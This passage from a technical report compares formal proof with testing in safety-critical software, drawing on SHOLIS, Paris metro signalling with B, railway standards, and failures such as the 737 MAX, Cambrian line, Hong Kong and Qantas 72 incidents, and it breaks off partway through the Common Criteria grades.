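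The ranking of languages still holds, because it does not depend on whether testing had finished everywhere. Daniels agrees that the SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program, and that generated code had fewer than handwritten code. But there was only one SPARK program, and suppliers differed so much that the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada one. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, asked whether the SPARK result came from the language or from better programmers, and the data are not enough to tell.

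They also do not show how much proof contributed. The SPARK program ran on the mission computer, and its engineers had specified it in precise tables that relate every input to an output. Daniels remembers it as formally proved. But according to Chapman, who worked at Praxis, Lockheed used only the basic flow analysis before coverage testing, and the proofs were done later in Britain. The low rate is therefore better evidence for the value of exact requirements and a strict language than for the value of proof. The best generated Ada program had a rate close to that of the SPARK program without using SPARK.

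Lockheed did report large savings on testing. Chapman reports that it saved 80% of the budget it had expected to spend on Level A coverage testing, thanks partly to its formal requirements and mature processes. Lockheed still ran the tests, but it had to repeat them less often because fewer errors were left in the code. In one case, engineers spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding a data-flow error that the Examiner located with about an hour's work.

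### Counting faults on SHOLIS

SHOLIS, a smaller system, offers a better comparison. It tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land by checking sensor readings against the limits for that type of helicopter, and it sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software. King, Hammond and colleagues believed SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 version of 00-55 (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000).

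The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, and proved about 150 statements about it, mostly by hand. Many of these proofs checked that an operation had a defined and consistent result in every situation where the crew might use it. The program contained 14,000 lines of executable statements and 20,000 lines of annotations for proof. It produced about 9,000 verification conditions, of which 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflow. The Simplifier proved 6,800 of the 9,000 automatically. The engineers proved nearly all the rest interactively, but had to argue informally for some, for instance where they had no formal description of a hardware device.

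The team recorded which activity found each fault and how much of the project's 19 person-years each activity took. The percentages below come from the team's earlier paper, *The Value of Verification* (1999). For activities whose main purpose was to find faults, the last column shows the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
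| Specification | 3.5% | 5% | |
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding, informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% | |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Management and other work | 8% | 32% | |

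The Z proofs found as many faults as unit testing for a tenth of the effort, roughly six months of one person's time compared with nearly five years. This count includes clerical errors. In 2000 King and colleagues left out simple documentation errors, which gave a total of 330 faults, and Z proof still ranked first, followed by system validation. Integration testing overtakes code proof on this stricter count, as David Mentré pointed out in a message that Ladkin answered in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (2016). The lower rankings are fragile because integration testing found only a handful of faults, so a few more or fewer can change its rank.

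The order of the work also affected how many faults each activity could find. Z proof was the first verification activity, so it had the most faults left to find, though two teams had already reviewed the specification. Code proof had fewer left to find because much of the unit testing was already complete. King and colleagues checked a sample of the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have exposed those too.

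While the proofs were under way, an independent team used the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The test writers' main task was to produce tests, which proved useful later, but the gap is still wide. Part of it came from close reading rather than logic. King and colleagues sort 32 of the faults by type, and in ten of these the proof would have succeeded despite the fault. The engineer noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour, or left a value open, because constructing a proof meant understanding every line.

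The activities also found different kinds of fault:

- Code proof mostly found run-time errors that could happen only in very unlikely circumstances. It also revealed a sequence of button presses that put the system into an invalid state, which a developer then reproduced on the test installation.
- Unit testing found faults in two small but critical calculations where rounding mattered. SPARK's model of arithmetic was too simple for a proof to detect them.
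- System validation testing often found mistakes in the requirements, or in their translation into Z, which the code proofs took as given.

Bev Littlewood doubted that faults per day of effort was the right measure. Littlewood (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, cited old IBM data in which 30% of the faults found in operation were so rare that each would appear at most once in 5,000 years of use. Removing many such faults hardly improves reliability. King and colleagues had not analysed severity, and the rare overflows that code proof found may well be of this kind. The objection is weaker for Z proof, where a contradiction in an alarm's specification could affect every ship.

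SHOLIS disproved the suppliers' claim that 00-55 was impossible to meet. Conditions were favourable, with a single program on a single processor and four proof engineers who already had years of experience in formal methods. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company that sold SPARK, and they accept that 330 faults from one commercial project are too few to be conclusive. The system had not yet entered service, so there were no field failures to compare with the faults found.

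The project also offers little evidence of how a certifier weighs a proof, because the customer did not inspect any of the proofs. The engineers proved that run-time errors could not occur, so they switched off Ada's automatic checks for them in the running program, which made it fast enough. They still kept every kind of test, whereas engineers on the Paris metro gave up unit testing for the software they had proved.

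## Paris metro signalling: proof in place of unit and integration tests

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, turned to proof after testing had missed dangerous faults. In the late 1980s it equipped line A of the regional express network with SACEM, an automatic train protection system that let trains run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. Engineers had finished validating the software by testing when trials on the line showed unsafe behaviour. According to Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, a few experts then attempted a formal proof by hand, which allowed engineers to fix safety bugs that testing had not found. Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, counts ten unsafe bugs.

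Bonvoisin, who ran RATP's reliability and safety division, saw this as a sign that proof might be superior to testing. But the first warning came from a trial of the whole system on real track. The episode is evidence for preferring proof to the earlier test campaigns, and also for keeping the track trials.

The experts had proved that the code met its postconditions. The certification authorities then asked for a check of the postconditions themselves, according to Dehbonei and Mejia (1994) in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*. So engineers wrote a formal specification of the finished modules and derived new postconditions from it, which were more complete than the first set. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, say the specification was in B, a method devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of SACEM's experts. Dmitrieva says it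 was in Z, the earlier notation that the SHOLIS engineers also used.

### Building the proof with the program

On SACEM the proof came after the code. With B, engineers write the two together, starting from an abstract model of what the software must do. Each module of the model has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, a statement that must be true before and after every operation. The most important invariants come from the safety team, which works out the states that could lead to an accident. Dehbonei and Mejia give this one for a train protection system:

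*current speed* > *maximum allowed speed* ⇒ *emergency brake* = TRUE

A tool then generates proof obligations, B's counterpart to SPARK's verification conditions. Suppose an operation stores a new speed reading and does nothing else. Its obligation is that if the invariant was true beforehand, it is still true afterwards. A train moving at 50 under a limit of 60 with its brake off satisfies the invariant. If the next reading is 70, the train is over the limit with its brake still off, so the obligation is false and the proof fails. If the engineer makes the operation apply the brake whenever the reading exceeds the limit, the obligation becomes true for every possible reading.

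Engineers then refine the model, rewriting it in stages until it resembles a program. The abstract model might record the occupied sections of track as a set, such as {3, 7}. A refinement could use a table with one cell per section, and a linking statement that a section belongs to the set exactly when its cell is TRUE. When a train enters section 8, the abstract operation adds 8 to the set and the refined one writes TRUE in cell 8. The proof must show that the linking statement still holds. If the engineer had written to cell 9 by mistake, the proof would fail.

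The last version uses a restricted part of the language without sets or "for all" statements (Leuschel, *Programming in B*, 2024). A tool translates this version into a conventional language, usually Ada. Since each version agrees with the one before it, the last version still has the properties proved for the first.

Dehbonei and Mejia argue that the proofs make unit tests unnecessary, because the obligations cover every path through every operation for all values of the variables. Most integration tests are also unnecessary, because whenever one module calls another, an obligation requires the call to meet the second module's conditions. Engineers only have to check the interfaces between B modules and software written in other ways. Functional tests are still needed because they compare the software with what the customer wanted, which no proof obligation does.

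### What RATP kept on line 14

In 1993 RATP began paying for an industrial version of the B tools, Atelier B. Two years later it required its supplier, Matra Transport International (now part of Siemens), to use B on Météor, the new driverless line 14. The line opened in October 1998. Its trains report their positions to trackside computers, which work out the occupied sections and send each automatic train a point it must not pass.

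The safety-critical software consisted of about 115,000 lines of B, which the tools translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. The software generated 27,800 proof obligations, and Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) report in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* that all were proved. The automatic prover proved most of them, and Matra's engineers proved the other 2,254 (about 8%) interactively.

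Matra dropped unit and integration tests for this software, but functional tests and trials of the equipment on the line remained. RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, using methods different from the supplier's. Its team analysed the written specifications, listed the properties that the software should have, and built 23 models of the safety functions in another notation. The team used the models to derive more than 5,000 tests and their expected results, and ran the tests on the real equipment connected to a simulator.

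This second validation produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Proof therefore replaced the supplier's low-level tests on a project where the customer was running its own large test campaign.

The 400 criticisms concern the part of the work that B cannot check. The requirements for Météor began as written documents, and people had to judge whether the abstract model matched them.

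People also had to check some of the rules used in the proofs. When the prover cannot complete a proof, an engineer can add a mathematical rule for it to use. If the rule is false, the prover can accept a faulty program. For example, an engineer might add the rule that if *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* × *c* ≤ *b* × *c*, which is false when *c* is negative (2 is less than 3, but −2 is greater than −3). Several of the rules that engineers added on Météor were wrong, and finding them required checking the rules separately from the proofs that used them.

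Later projects have needed many such rules. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes train protection software with 23,000 obligations, for which engineers added 3,000 rules. A tool proved 85% of the rules and people proved the rest by hand. The method has also worked on larger programs. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a controller with 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 obligations.

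The proofs end at the last version of the model, so the running system's correctness also depends on the translator, the compiler and the processor. Atelier B itself had no formal proof. Météor guarded against execution faults with a coded processor, which attaches a check code to each value so that the system can detect most computation errors.

### The data that describe the track

Matra kept the program separate from the description of the line, so that the same code could serve different stretches of track. The description includes the layout, the position of the points and the length of the trains. The proofs depended on these data having certain properties, for instance that each track section joined up correctly with the next. If somebody enters a downhill slope as an uphill one, even a proved program will calculate the wrong braking curve for that track.

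RATP therefore validated the data separately. Boulanger and Gallardo describe a tool that worked backwards from the equipment's data to the original description of the line, then compared the two. This comparison alone revealed a great many errors. A second tool checked safety properties case by case, and found real problems as well as acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for. Missing data also played a part in later signalling failures on Britain's Cambrian line and in Hong Kong.

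Elsewhere, people still did this work by hand in the early 2000s. Lecomte and colleagues say it usually took more than six months to check some 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, and the data kept changing in the meantime. Engineers now write the rules in B's notation, and a tool checks every item in minutes. Writing the rules takes much longer, and independent engineers have to read and test them, but the rules can be reused when the data change. RATP has used its own tool, OVADO, on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

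Checking data this way is easier to justify than proving a program, because the tool can check every item in a finite set. It also doesn't require suppliers to change how they work. Lecomte and colleagues have found that companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods make a job about ten times faster. They give Météor as an example of a customer's requirement and data validation as an example of the speed-up.

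### How much "no bug found" means

The best-known claim about Météor is that nobody has found a bug in the proved software. Matra's engineers made the claim in 1999. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for ClearSy, the company that distributes Atelier B, repeat it and add that once the proof was complete, no bugs appeared in functional validation, integration validation, on-site testing or service. Bonvoisin, writing for the operator in 2016, said the software had not needed modification since the line opened.

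The 110 anomalies that RATP's team found seem to contradict the claim about functional validation. Both accounts could be true if the team was testing versions whose proofs were unfinished, or if some anomalies lay in code outside the B model. The team may also have counted behaviour that matched the specification but was unsafe. Boulanger and Gallardo worked in parallel with Matra's validation and covered three versions of the software. They do not give the cause or date of each anomaly, but they say that Matra corrected all the safety-critical ones before the final release. Because the software that entered service had gone through both the proofs and RATP's tests, its service record cannot show how well the proofs would have worked alone.

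Later publications add little detail. Boulanger's slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, say that the line has run "without problem" since 1998. When RATP extended the line, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credited B with more than 25 years of reliability and quoted RATP's Claude Hennebert, who had said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY describes the software as "initially developed" with B but does not say how much of the original code is still running. The claims come from the supplier, the operator that had paid for the tools, and the toolmaker, and none of them has published a fault log with its claim.

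According to Boulanger, the line had 19 trains. If all of them had run for 18 hours a day over the 18 years to 2016, their onboard software would have accumulated about 2.2 million hours. By the 3/*T* rule, that many hours without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in about 750,000 hours. That is a very good rate for software, but it is more than 1,000 times higher than one failure in a billion hours.

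SACEM, too, has shown no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation, according to Bonvoisin, although its programmers wrote the code in the ordinary way and the experts proved it afterwards. Together, the two records are better evidence for adding proof to thorough testing than for building software with B in particular.

B has nevertheless become a normal way to build metro software. Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, and Alstom's system, which also uses B, is used on more than 100 metro lines worldwide. Published figures on cost are rarer. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European project that forecast the benefits of formal methods in railways at about five times their cost.

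### What the railway standards accept

From 2001, suppliers of railway software in Europe worked to the standard EN 50128. It grades software by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and 4. A supplier that does not use a "highly recommended" technique must record its reasons for using something else, unless it uses a combination of techniques that the standard has already approved. Bonvoisin notes that EN 50128 still allowed development based entirely on testing, even for the most critical software.

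Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in November 2023, and European countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The text, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), approves two combinations for checking software components at SIL 3 and 4:

- formal proof, dynamic testing and measurement of code coverage;
- static analysis, dynamic testing and measurement of code coverage.

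In these combinations, proof is an alternative to static analysis, but dynamic testing (running the program) is mandatory at both levels. The assessor must accept an approved combination and may question only whether the supplier applied it correctly, so suppliers have an easy route to approval without proof.

A project may drop a development step, such as the unit testing Matra dropped, if it justifies doing so and the validator, who has to agree to the software's release, consents. Tests of the integrated software can also count towards the coverage of its components. According to an advisory annex, formal proofs can reduce the need for some activities, but there is no equivalent of aviation's DO-333. The decision therefore depends more on the individual assessor, who must be independent of the project team but may work for the supplier or the customer, as RATP's own assessment team does.

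CENELEC treats track data in much the same way. It highly recommends formal proof of the data at SIL 3 and 4, but functional testing is mandatory at every level. Neither of the approved combinations includes proof.

The introduction gives one reason for keeping the tests. CENELEC states there that nobody yet knows how to prove a fairly complex safety-related program free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. The 400 criticisms on Météor support this for specifications. The statement is too sweeping for code if it means that nobody can prove that a program meets its specification, since Matra's proofs were meant to do that.

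In EN 50716, CENELEC also advises against machine learning at SIL 1 to 4, because engineers cannot trace requirements through a trained model to its parts or tell how much of its behaviour their tests have covered. Suppliers may still use it if they record their reasons. According to *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, a draft amendment will clarify these provisions without changing the technical requirements.

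### Proving software that others have written

When RATP began renewing its older metro lines in the early 2000s, it wanted B again. It could not insist on the method, because only Alstom and Siemens were using it and European procurement law required fair competition. RATP instead asked in its tenders for B or "another method should it present an equivalent proving capacity", and bidders had to demonstrate the equivalence. Some suppliers offered methods that used mathematical models to generate code or run automatic checks but included no proof.

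RATP responded by acquiring tools that could prove software after its developers had finished it. It gave them to Ansaldo for the trackside controller on line 3, and to Thales for the equipment that sets routes on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. From 2010 RATP also did such proofs itself, independently of the suppliers' validation, using an approach called PERF. A translator turns the supplier's source code into a formal model. RATP's engineers write down the safety requirements and their assumptions about the software's surroundings, and a proof engine tries to show that the model meets the requirements. If the engine fails, it produces a counterexample, and an engineer must determine whether the software is wrong or the assumptions allow something that cannot happen.

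RATP applied PERF to the onboard controller for line 5 and the train control system for line 13, among others. Bonvoisin reports that every use revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time for the supplier to fix them before the system entered service. This is stronger evidence against relying on tests alone than Météor's clean record, because the software had already been through validation when PERF found the bugs. Bonvoisin does not say how many bugs there were or how likely each was to cause an accident. No one had a fresh team of testers look for bugs that PERF had missed.

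The second team may also deserve some of the credit. Bonvoisin says that writing requirements in a formal language exposes their ambiguities and inaccuracies, and the SHOLIS engineers found many of their faults this way. A careful independent reading might have caught some of the same bugs without a prover.

Using PERF on a product for the first time costs about as much as conventional validation, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. After that, they can repeat the proofs cheaply whenever the software changes. RATP found that using proof instead of validation tests cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. As at Airbus and Dassault, the savings depend on how often engineers revise the software.

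By 2016 Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered, but not the safety of the whole system. A train control system can contain equipment from several suppliers, and even if each part meets its own requirements, those requirements together may fail to prevent a collision. RATP had therefore started a project to prove the safety argument for the whole system using Event-B, a version of B that covers equipment and operating procedures as well as software. ClearSy had already done this for a New York subway line. Lecomte and colleagues say that an earlier approach, using a single model of an entire signalling system, was too long and still left out details the safety argument needed, such as how the distance between signals and points depends on a train's braking. They now use a collection of models of one or two pages each, which people without expertise in B can read and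 challenge.

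## Certified systems that failed in service

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident to a modern aircraft came from faulty verification. If they are right, the problems in aviation, too, come mainly from requirements. Their claim can be checked against official documents on two aircraft types and two railways. The documents describe no formal proof of the software involved, so these failures are not evidence against any proof that a certifier relied on. The failures do show what a proof would have had to cover, and whether an ordinary test would have worked as well.

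### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, whose new engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with a software function called MCAS, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors reported too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the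 reading was still too high five seconds later.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees.

The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017 as a new version of an older 737. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had considered that MCAS might wrongly move the stabiliser as far as it could. It rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would notice the movement and correct it at once. When pilots tried the fault in a simulator, Boeing produced it by moving the stabiliser directly, not by feeding in a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and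 alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews that met the fault responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on the flight before it crashed.

Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not tried repeated MCAS activations or the full 2.5 degrees of movement available to MCAS at low speed, according to AirlineRatings. They concluded, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

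The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its requirements asked, so a proof that the code matched them would have succeeded without preventing the accidents. An attempt to prove that no single false sensor reading can repeatedly push the nose down would have failed straight away, with a counterexample much like the Lion Air flight. But engineers prove such a statement only if somebody requires it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the civil aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, but Boeing had not rated this hazard as catastrophic. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) put the use of a single sensor first on its list of safety issues.

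Even without such a requirement, Boeing might have caught the problem by starting the same simulator session with a false sensor reading. The pilots would then have faced the shaking column and the contradictory alerts together. No proof could have replaced that session, because the pilots' reactions can only enter a proof as assumptions.

The FAA also asked a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA to review the approval. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changes to existing aircraft. That rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect or the interactions between systems and people. MCAS had grown from a fairly mild function for high-speed turns into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speed. The panel warned that an aircraft can comply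 with every regulation and still be unsafe.

### Corrupted data on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark descended without a command. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to French investigators cited in Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. EASA describes a limited loss of altitude and an otherwise uneventful flight, but Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the plane diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital.

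Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Its analysis showed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace version L104 of the computer with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. The order affected more than 6,000 aircraft, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall ?*, and the FAA issued a matching rule. EASA warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

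EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still lists the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation or the evidence on which EASA approved L104.

If Airbus is right about the radiation, the failure began in the hardware. A high-energy particle can hit a memory chip and flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In the earlier example of the train's stopping distance, the proved function returns 3,600 metres for a speed of 60, which is 111000010000 in binary. If a particle flips the first digit, the memory holds 1,552, and the train brakes more than two kilometres too late. The proof is still correct, but its conclusion holds only if a stored number stays the same until the program changes it.

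Engineers can avoid that assumption by adding a check code to each value, as on the Paris metro's Météor line, and proving that the check detects any single flipped bit. They can also test for the problem by flipping bits on purpose or putting the computer in a particle beam. Ordinary tests on the target hardware would almost never coincide with a particle strike, however many the engineers ran.

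It is harder to say which of the eight steps failed. If nobody had required enough protection against radiation, this was a requirement error. If the requirement existed and L104 did not meet it, verification failed, and the event may be a counterexample to what Bloomfield and Rushby had claimed a year earlier. The remedy is slight evidence for the second explanation. Airlines could fix the problem by returning to the previous version, which suggests that L104 had lost or weakened some protection, though EASA does not say so.

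### A screen that went on showing old data

Trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales receive their speed limits by radio. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a server passes them to the radio block centre, a computer that sends them to the trains. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how this system failed.

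Late on 19 October 2017 the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, so the server was supposed to send them again. This time the server sent nothing. But the signallers' screen showed all seven restrictions in force, which matched the printed list they had to check it against, and they let the trains run.

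Four trains used the line the next morning without the speed restrictions. The first three drivers reported nothing. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported the fault. People using a nearby level crossing needed the lower speed to have time to see a train and get across. Nobody was hurt.

The server's program ran several threads side by side, and one of them both sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen. When that thread failed, the screen kept showing what it had shown before the restart. RAIB thinks a corrupted database stopped the thread, but could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

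The approval had depended on signallers checking the speed data on a screen. The data needed SIL 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built the server only to SIL 2 and relied on the check to make up the difference. The check could do this only if the information on the screen travelled by a different path from the data it was meant to confirm, and nobody had written this down as a requirement.

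Much of the safety evidence came from a similar system still in development for a French high-speed line. The French version later switched to memory that survives a restart, because it would have been awkward for track staff to confirm the restrictions after every restart. This also removed the weakness, but only from the French version. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor in Britain, had asked for proof that somebody had fully assessed the French server, and had put the request in its most serious category. It closed the request after seeing a review by the French railway SNCF that dated from before the change.

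RAIB lists poorly defined requirements among the causes, but verification failed too. One written safety requirement was that the screen must always be consistent with the data received from the radio block centre. Ansaldo had assigned a test to this requirement, but the test did not check it.

To prove the requirement, an engineer would first have had to decide what it meant once the server had stopped processing new data, since an old picture is still consistent with the last data processed. Working that out could have exposed the shared thread, but only if the engineer used a model in which threads can fail. A proof that assumed every thread keeps running would have succeeded without revealing the fault. It would have been simpler to test the system by stopping the thread, restarting the radio block centre and looking at the screen. RAIB points out that such software has too many variables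 for tests alone, so engineers normally also analyse how it can fail. Ansaldo could not produce a record of any such analysis for this requirement.

### A coding error in Hong Kong

The new signalling system on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line failed during testing, before it had carried passengers. In the early hours of 18 March 2019, the operator, MTR, ran a drill with 34 trains to simulate the failure of both computers that normally control a section of the line. A third computer took over and let two trains enter the same crossover at Central station, where they collided at 19 and 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong, gives the details in its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

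The designers withheld some data from the third computer so that it would not copy whatever fault had stopped the other two. After taking over, it had to rebuild that data, including a list of conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the contractor discovered in June 2017 that the program did not follow this design, and corrected it in July. The correction contained a new error that kept the routine for rebuilding the conflict zones from running, so the crossover at Central was missing from the third computer's list.

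The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive but omitted the conflict zones. Engineers checked the software several times over the next 20 months without noticing the error. EMSD attributes this partly to the omission, which left the engineers with no written statement to compare the code with.

The evidence for letting the trains run was thin. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, had supplied a safety case and a safety certificate, both with restrictions. MTR's independent assessor had to judge only whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with trains. But it had warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in the system's safety assurance might lead to an unsafe incident. In February and March 2019 it added that it did not believe the system fully met recognised standards. EMSD's consultants found that people had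 mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the drill.

A simulation would have caught the error. After the collision, engineers ran the same version of the software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and it let both trains into the crossover again. EMSD found no record that anyone had fully simulated conflicting routes with the third computer in control. Roderick Smith, one of the experts it consulted, cautioned that testing complex software for every possible event may be impossible, since simulations cover only the situations their designers think of. That is true in general, but the third computer had been added for one situation, the failure of the other two, which made that situation an obvious one to test.

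A proof could also have caught the error, but only with the right specification. Let *Z* be the set of conflict zones in the computer's memory. An obvious safety property is:

for every zone *z* in *Z*, at most one train is in *z*.

After the third computer took over, *Z* did not include the crossover at Central, so the property did not apply to it and would have remained true while two trains collided there. The engineers would also have had to prove that *Z* contains every crossover on that part of the line, a task similar to RATP's checks of its track data.

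### How far the aviation record goes

Both railway failures involved poor verification as well as poor requirements. They do not contradict Bloomfield and Rushby, who were writing about aircraft, but they suggest that the pattern in aviation depends on how thoroughly the industry checks its code. In Hong Kong, an ordinary coding error caused a collision, and EMSD's consultants found that the development process had not met the European railway standards in the contract.

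On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when it twice pitched down without any command. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in 2011 that one of the aircraft's three air data units had been sending short spikes of false readings. Airbus had designed the flight control computers to filter these out by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after a spike. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real and push the nose down.

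This weakness had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 3,200 years to reach that total, so tests that imitate normal flight had almost no chance of finding the weakness. A model checker might have found it if the engineers had modeled the filter with one faulty unit that could send any values at any time. If they had assumed that a fault produces only one spike, the model checker would have missed it.

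Qantas 72 looks like a counterexample to the claim under Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of step 7, which includes showing that the specification satisfies the safety requirements. The filter was there to stop the controls from acting on bad data from a single unit, and the fault lay in its design, not in a programming mistake. The claim would still hold if it concerned only whether the code matches the specification.

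A software error also contributed to a near miss in 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up sharply. The same Australian bureau found that the error had let one of the aircraft's units use an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew returned to Perth and nobody was hurt, so the event does not appear in lists of accidents.

The number of relevant accidents is also small, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a count. Suppose there have been ten, none of them due to step 7. If step 7 caused a share *p* of such accidents overall, the chance of seeing none in ten would be (1 − *p*)^10. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%, so ten accidents with none due to step 7 would be compatible with a true share of up to about a quarter.

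The claim is therefore too absolute, but its main point stands. No coding error in an airliner is known to have done harm on the scale of the 737 MAX crashes, even though developers use little proof. This is a good reason not to require proof of the code for approval where developers already meet DO-178, and to put additional effort into hazards and requirements instead. Some of that effort could go into proof. For both the 737 MAX and Qantas 72, the design property most worth proving concerned what one faulty sensor or data unit could make the aircraft do.

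## The Common Criteria: what the highest security grades require to be proved

Security is an obvious use for proof, because proof also covers the inputs an attacker would search for. A rare fault on an aircraft can stay harmless for decades because the conditions that trigger it seldom arise, whereas someone attacking a passport chip can create those conditions on purpose and keep trying. The Common Criteria require formal proof at their two highest grades, but no grade allows a proof to replace a test or requires a proof of the program itself.

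### From security target to certificate

An evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the developer sets out the security requirements for one product, the threats it should withstand, and the assumptions about where customers will use it. The developer can start from a protection profile, a set of requirements for a category of products such as smart-card chips.

The developer then gives an independent laboratory the evidence, including design documents, test results and, at the higher grades, source code or circuit designs. The laboratory checks the evidence, runs its own tests, attacks the product and records its verdicts in a technical report, which usually stays confidential. A certification body reviews that work and, if it agrees, issues a certificate and a shorter public report. France's certification body is the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, while the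 Netherlands uses a company, TrustCB, which works with the interior ministry.

The developer often pays for the evaluation and has a large say in the security target, so a buyer should read the target before relying on the grade. The grade measures how thoroughly the evaluation checked the developer's claims, though Beckert, Bruns and Grebing point out in *Mind the Gap* that people commonly take it for a measure of security.

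### From class A1 to EAL7

The idea of a top grade based on proof comes from the US Department of Defense. Its 1983 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, ran from class D up to class A1. Class A1 required no more security features than the class below, but developers had to supply better evidence. They had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the top-level design, and argue that the design obeyed the model. An informal argument was enough to connect the design to the code, and testers still tried to break in.

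European governments wrote their own criteria, ITSEC, with E6 as the top grade. The Mondex electronic purse, a smart card that stored money, reached E6. Its engineers specified it in Z, the notation used on SHOLIS, and did the proofs with pen and paper. They proved nothing about the source code. The Common Criteria replaced both sets of criteria in 1999.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The table gives the main requirements of the top four, as Common Criteria (2022) defines them. A "semi-formal" notation, such as the class diagrams that programmers draw, has fixed rules but not a full mathematical meaning.

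| Grade | Formal modelling | Design description | Testing | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | None | All interfaces and modules, in ordinary language | Tests of the interfaces and basic design; the laboratory repeats a sample and adds its own | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | None | Semi-formal; well-structured internals | Tests also reach individual modules | Moderate |
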